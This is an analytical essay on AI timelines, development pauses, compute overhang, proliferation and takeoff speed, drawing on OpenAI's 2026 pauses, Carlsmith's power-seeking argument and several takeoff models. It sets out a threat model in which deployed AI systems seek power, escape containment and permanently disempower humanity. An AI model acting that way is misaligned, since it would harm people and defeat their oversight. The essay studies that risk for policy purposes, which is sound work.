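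Both pauses were too short to show whether progress catches up afterward. At a growth rate of 15 times a year, effective compute increases by about 9% in 11 days and 11% in two weeks. Nobody could detect a gain that small in the next model's results. Much of OpenAI's other research also continued during the first pause.

The company's later releases don't settle the question either. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after training resumed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Hindustan Times describes a "lackluster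 debut" and a mixed public response, which concern sales and opinion rather than capability. It's impossible to tell whether GPT-6.2 would have been better or worse without the pause.

The pauses are more informative about what happens to chips. On 7 August OpenAI imposed extra security rules on work with its Astra models. OpenAI reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while use on other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, because researchers quickly found other uses for the chips. A law that banned only the most advanced training would probably have a similar effect, and companies might move the chips back just as quickly when the ban ended.

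Restarting the restricted work took longer. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its projects one at a time, gave priority to safety research, and still had a significant number of Astra projects on hold in mid-August. It also now requires more monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. As with recombinant DNA, the work resumed under stricter rules. But OpenAI chose those rules itself and could take its time, whereas a company that had waited five years for a ban to expire might be ready to start a training run the day it ended.

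## Whether risk rises or falls as timelines lengthen

Powerful AI could arrive later even without a pause, and its timing affects other dangers besides a sudden jump. People who fear short timelines usually argue that an early arrival makes nearly everything worse at once, because alignment remains unsolved, institutions are weak and companies that expect to finish soon race harder. If so, multiplying together an average probability for each danger gives too low a total. Overhang and proliferation complicate the argument that earlier is worse, because both can grow with time.

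### Dangers that rise and fall together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. The premises are that, by 2070:

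1. Developers will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
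5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. The result will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Short timelines could make alignment harder (premise 3), push companies to deploy systems carelessly (premise 4) and give governments less chance to correct mistakes (premise 5). But on long timelines, proliferation could make premise 4 more likely, because Carlsmith lists the number of relevant actors as a risk factor for careless deployment. Overhang could likewise make premise 5 more likely, because he considers the speed of takeoff when he asks whether people could correct mistakes. Deliberate misuse would add a separate risk, because his argument covers only misaligned systems that seek power.

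A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose that short and long timelines are equally likely, and that a catastrophe happens if researchers fail to align the first very powerful systems and people then fail to contain them. The probabilities for containment assume that alignment has failed.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
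| Containment fails, if it gets easier with time | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Containment fails, if it gets harder with time | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, whether containment gets easier or harder. The true probability of catastrophe is the average of the risks on the two timelines. If containment gets easier with time, it is

(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.27

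and if containment gets harder, it is

(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.225

The difference from 0.2475 is the covariance, which measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together as timelines vary. With two equally likely timelines, it equals the change in the probability of alignment failure between the short and long timelines, multiplied by the same change for containment failure and divided by four. The covariance here is 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.0225 if both failures become less likely with longer timelines, and −0.0225 if one becomes less likely and the other more likely.

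The usual claim is therefore right when every danger shrinks with time, and wrong in the other direction when one of them grows enough. In this example, the correction to the total is only about 9% either way, but the comparison between timelines changes much more. If containment gets easier with time, the risk is 42% on short timelines and 12% on long ones, so an early arrival is three and a half times as dangerous. If containment gets harder, the risks are 24% and 21%. Long timelines would be more dangerous only if containment failed on them more than 80% of the time. A danger that grows with time can therefore remove most of the benefit of a long timeline and still leave it safer than a short one.

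These effects compound with more premises. If short and long timelines are equally likely, and each of six premises has a probability of 0.8 on short timelines and 0.6 on long ones, multiplying the six averages of 0.7 gives a risk of about 12%. The correct figure is about 15%, the average of 26% on short timelines and 5% on long ones. If three of the six premises instead rise from 0.6 on short timelines to 0.8 on long ones, the risk is 11% on both.

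Carlsmith's method avoids the mistake if people follow it carefully, since each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. In the example, alignment fails twice as often on short timelines, so someone who supposes that alignment has failed should raise their probability of short timelines from one half to two thirds. If containment gets easier with time, its chance of failing is then 0.6 instead of 0.55, and 0.45 × 0.6 gives the correct 0.27. The error comes from estimating each premise without considering what the others imply about timelines.

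### What makes each danger grow

Judging which premises become more likely with time requires knowing what makes each danger grow. Some dangers depend on how much time passes, some on whether there is a pause, and some on the state of the field when AI arrives.

| Cause | What gets more dangerous | What gets safer |
|---|---|---|
| More calendar time | Chips get cheaper and methods spread, so more groups can afford a given system | Researchers learn more about alignment, and governments and software owners have time to prepare |
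| A pause | Chips and methods may build up unused, and rivals catch up with the leaders | Leading developers stop racing while the pause holds, and researchers can study existing models |
| The state of the field on arrival | Unspent money, idle chips and undiscovered methods leave room for sudden growth | Experience with slightly weaker systems helps people prepare for stronger ones |

Chips in 2040 will cost about the same whether AGI arrives late because it is hard to build or because companies doubt it will be profitable. All long timelines therefore involve some proliferation, although a pause that stopped chip purchases would slow it. The share of available chips that developers use can vary much more, since those who build AGI in 2030 might have used nearly all of them or barely begun to spend.

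An early arrival has some advantages for safety. Carlsmith notes that his argument doesn't depend on when AI arrives, but that timelines can affect how much people can learn about future risks from today's systems. AGI that arrives soon will probably resemble models that researchers can already examine, whereas if it takes thirty years, they may spend much of that time studying a design that developers later abandon. The benefit of extra years therefore depends partly on whether the methods stay similar, which is easier to arrange during a pause than while researchers are still searching for a method that works.

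The dangers also affect one another. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. All else equal, fewer actors would then matter, and one of them would be more likely to gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. A jump after a pause could thus leave fewer developers with dangerous AI during takeoff. Adding the worst case for overhang to the worst case for proliferation may combine two outcomes that are unlikely to occur together.

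### Learning that AI is hard and choosing to delay it

The reason AGI arrives late can matter as much as the date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to be easy, so that developers could build it in 2028, or hard, so that nobody could before 2040. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AGI is easy and 20% if it is hard, which makes 30% overall. Someone who then learns that AGI is hard should lower their estimate to 20%, even though the discovery hasn't made anything safer.

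Suppose that AGI is easy and governments hold it back until 2040. The estimate of 20% doesn't apply here, even though the date is the same. If AGI were hard, developers would spend the twelve years building stronger models, watching how they behave and using new chips as they came. During a pause, researchers would have only the models of 2028 to study, while chips and perhaps methods accumulated. The risk might fall from 40% to 25% if researchers used the time well, or rise to 45% if developers used the backlog all at once when the pause ended.

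Governments that could keep a pause agreement for twelve years would probably also be unusually good at cooperating and monitoring chips, and would still have those abilities when AGI arrived. A delay that happens because AI is hard to build doesn't bring this advantage. But the advantage partly reflects which governments can sustain a long pause, so it doesn't show that pausing would make weaker governments more capable.

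Evidence that the world would be safer if AGI were hard to build isn't evidence that a pause would make it equally safe. Similarly, if a pause would create a dangerous compute overhang, that isn't a reason to be alarmed by news that AI is harder than expected.

Published timelines usually change because of evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) reports that his median date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had found that the length of coding task AI can manage was doubling about every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and had lowered his estimate of how long those tasks need to be. Three months earlier, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had pushed back their forecast for full coding automation by 3 to 5 years,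 mainly because they had improved their model. Neither revision is evidence of what would happen if a government deliberately changed the date.

### Whether models link early AGI to a slow takeoff

OpenAI's 2023 argument requires that earlier AGI make takeoff slower. In two detailed models of AI progress, earlier AGI mostly goes with faster takeoff.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson (2023) assumes that capability rises continuously with effective compute. More capable AI can do more of the economy's work, which attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. This period ends about where takeoff in Bostrom's sense begins. Davidson expects the next period, from AGI to superintelligence, to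 take less than a year unless people choose to go slower.

His estimates depend heavily on how hard AGI is, which he expresses as the number of operations needed to train it with 2020 algorithms.

| Length of takeoff | Probability if AGI needs about 10³⁶ operations | Probability if AGI needs about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

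The operation counts are medians of wide distributions, and the probabilities assume that AGI arrives by 2100. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives earlier and takeoff is faster. AGI that isn't very hard to build can't be vastly harder than AI that does a fifth of the work, so developers need less further progress to get from one to the other. Davidson's model rarely produced a takeoff of more than ten years unless he assumed that AGI needs at least 10³⁸ operations.

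Early AGI tends to come with a fast takeoff across all the possible worlds, but he finds the opposite when he holds the difficulty of AGI fixed. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years makes AGI arrive three years later. When there is a wide gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it, the weaker systems arrive early and have longer to speed up research, which brings AGI sooner.

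This second finding supports OpenAI's argument only if the early arrival of AGI causes the slow takeoff. In Davidson's model, the slow takeoff causes the early arrival, because useful weaker systems speed up the work. A company that brings AGI forward by spending more on chips hasn't made weaker AI useful any sooner relative to AGI, so it can't count on a slower takeoff.

Room to increase spending is another reason to doubt OpenAI's claim. Davidson thinks that takeoffs of less than a year would rely heavily on developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips for training. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. A developer whose largest run uses 1% of the world's chips could in principle use 100 times as many, which would cover half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. A developer already using a quarter of the world's chips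 could use only four times as many, which would cover about 15% of the gap. If timelines are long, Davidson expects this source of growth to be closer to running out, and perhaps rapid chip progress too.

An early AGI could therefore take off faster because its developers would still have more room to expand. This room is itself an overhang, so OpenAI may have been right that overhang makes takeoff faster but wrong to assume that there is less of it early on. The amount of overhang at a given date depends on how much of the world's compute the largest training runs use. Even during the 2026 shortage, one large data centre could have run a bigger training job than any publicly known one.

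Davidson also describes a backlog of hardware that grows with time. If nobody can train AGI by about 2035, he expects the world to have enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems. Developers could use it to get better results from AI that falls short of AGI, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. He thinks this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years if AGI needs 10³⁶ operations. Some of the hardware that builds up on a long timeline would then be in use before AGI arrives, and people would see AI get stronger along the way. A pause on training runs alone would still allow developers to do this, but a ban on new capabilities would not.

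*Takeoff speeds update*, a LessWrong post, reruns Davidson's model with newer data. It raises the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5 to about 12 times a year, and assumes that AI from late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. These changes move the predicted date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. The 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between partial and full automation is unchanged, but developers cross it sooner. Without AI's help in research, crossing it would take about 10 years at the old growth rate and 3.7 years at the new one.

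Short timelines and a fast takeoff can also go together because whatever makes effective compute grow faster, whether investment, competition or better methods, both shortens the wait for AGI and speeds up takeoff. In the post's central scenario, takeoff up to AGI is still fairly slow, but the effective compute of the largest models then grows about ten-billion-fold in the two years around full automation. A company could therefore slow takeoff by speeding up AI development only if the speedup ended before takeoff began.

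The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the next stage in more detail, in which AI first automates coding and then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, b is the time each doubling of AI's speedup to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took, if only research taste is improving. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when b is 0.7 and about 13 years when b is 1.2, the model's median value. Growing compute would make the second case much faster.

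In 17% of all the simulations, b is below 0.7, which means a very fast takeoff. The share is 35% among simulations in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, so short timelines roughly double the chance of such a takeoff. The authors give two reasons. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after AI can do all the coding, and the model assumes that fast improvement in coding tends to go with fast improvement in research taste. Because the second reason is an assumption, the size of the correlation is weaker evidence than the simulations might suggest.

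Kokotajlo doubts his own model's result. He writes that part of him expects an extremely fast takeoff on longer timelines, because of "the vast amounts of compute that will have piled up by then". He adds that the first methods to reach the relevant level would be inefficient, which presumably leaves a lot of room to improve them on the same hardware. This is the overhang argument, which his model contradicts, and he says he wants to think about it more. His reason is strongest if a new idea finally makes AGI possible, as in Shulman and Sandberg's scenario.

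*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrects an earlier takeoff model by adding the time developers need to train a new AI model before they can benefit from better algorithms. This makes the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that other sequential steps, which the takeoff model leaves out, would make takeoff last at least six months. But the takeoff model also leaves out AI that speeds up chip research and manufacturing, and Halstead thinks including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

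The same update clarifies that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The authors admit that they hadn't made this clear before, and that some of them had ignored government slowdowns even though their documentation implied an adjustment for them. Under that assumption, the model's link between timelines and takeoff depends on how hard AI is to develop and how fast research goes, so it provides almost no evidence about a takeoff that begins after chips have accumulated under a ban.

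The models are therefore a reason to expect a faster takeoff if we learn that AGI is near. They are much weaker evidence about whether a pause would make takeoff faster or slower, and neither model supports the idea that a company can slow takeoff simply by reaching AGI sooner.

### Forecasts of catastrophe by arrival date

The most direct test would be to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives in 2028, and how likely if it arrives in 2040. Carlsmith's estimate can't be used for this comparison because it is one person's probability that an existential catastrophe happens by 2070 and that all six premises of his argument are true. He calls the estimate subjective and "highly-unstable", and put it at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% in May 2022.

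A forecast with a deadline combines the chance that AI arrives in time with the danger it poses if it does. Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, whenever it arrived. If they think it has a 50% chance of arriving early enough to cause one by 2070, their estimate of the risk by that date is 5%. If they later become sure that it will arrive in time, their estimate doubles to 10%, though they don't think AI has become more dangerous. Carlsmith's note about his higher estimate doesn't explain the increase, so it doesn't show that he considers early AI more dangerous than late AI.

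The AI Futures Project's updates forecast when AI will reach certain milestones but don't estimate the chance of catastrophe for each date. Davidson gives probabilities for the length of takeoff, which affects the danger but doesn't determine it. Combining these forecasts wouldn't produce a risk for each arrival date, because someone would still have to judge how well alignment research, governments and defences would do by then.

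A useful question would ask about the chance of catastrophe within a set period after AGI arrives, such as ten years. With a fixed end date, late AI could look safer simply because less time remained. The question would also include the reason AGI arrives when it does. Forecasters asked about AGI in 2040 may each assume a different cause, such as technical difficulty, a successful treaty or a collapse in investment, which would make their answers hard to compare. Asking separately about AGI delayed by technical difficulty and AGI delayed by governments would show whether they disagree about the danger of AI or the danger of pauses.

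### Where delay stops helping

Even without such forecasts, one can work out how risk might fall and then rise as a delay gets longer. Alignment research could reduce the risk of misalignment quickly at first, then more slowly as researchers use up the easier ideas. Proliferation could start small and speed up as prices fall. Delay makes people safer as long as alignment research removes more danger than proliferation adds, so risk is lowest when another month of delay would add as much danger as it removes.

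Suppose that the danger from misalignment starts at A and halves every h years, while the danger from proliferation starts at B and doubles every d years. Ignoring the small chance that both cause a catastrophe, the total risk after a delay of t years is

risk = A × 2^(−t ÷ h) + B × 2^(t ÷ d)

and it is lowest after

t = log₂(A × d ÷ (B × h)) ÷ (1 ÷ h + 1 ÷ d) years

As an illustration, let misalignment start at 20% and halve every five years, and let proliferation start at 1%.

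| Danger from proliferation doubles every | Safest length of delay | Total risk at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3 years | 15.5% |
| 5 years | 10.8 years | 8.9% |
| 10 years | 17.7 years | 5.1% |

Without delay, the risk is 21%. If proliferation doubles every two years, a four-year delay lowers the risk to about 15%, but a ten-year delay raises it to about 37%. If proliferation doubles every ten years, a ten-year delay lowers the risk to 7%. People who disagree about whether delay is good may therefore disagree mainly about how long it should be or how fast the danger from proliferation grows.

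These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but some of the factors that would determine them can be observed. Falling training costs, the lag of open-weight models and the security of model weights affect how quickly dangerous AI spreads, and the success of defences affects how much harm it does. The risk from misalignment depends on whether alignment research keeps making progress without stronger models. If research could never remove more than half of the initial 20%, the safest delay in the middle row would be 8.3 years instead of 10.8, and the total risk would still be 16%.

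The turning point depends partly on what people do. Tracking chips or keeping dangerous weights private could slow proliferation, which would make a longer delay worthwhile. If defences improved fast enough, the danger from proliferation could even shrink, and there would be no turning point. If governments did none of this, the turning point might come within a few years.

Overhang alone could produce a different pattern, in which short pauses do harm and long ones help. In the earlier example of a 24-month takeoff, a six-month pause could store up 4.5 months of normal progress. If the backlog keeps growing at that rate, developers use all of it at once, and a month of takeoff is worth two months before it, the six-month pause does net harm because it loses the equivalent of nine pre-takeoff months and gains only six. A 32-month pause eliminates all 24 months of takeoff, so a longer pause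 loses no more. A pause breaks even at four years, and a five-year pause leaves people the equivalent of 12 pre-takeoff months better off.

Developers would probably use the backlog more slowly than this, but the example shows that a short pause can do harm even when a longer one would help. If proliferation also grows throughout, risk could rise, fall and then rise again, so the arguments about a six-month pause in 2023 are a poor guide to a ten-year pause.
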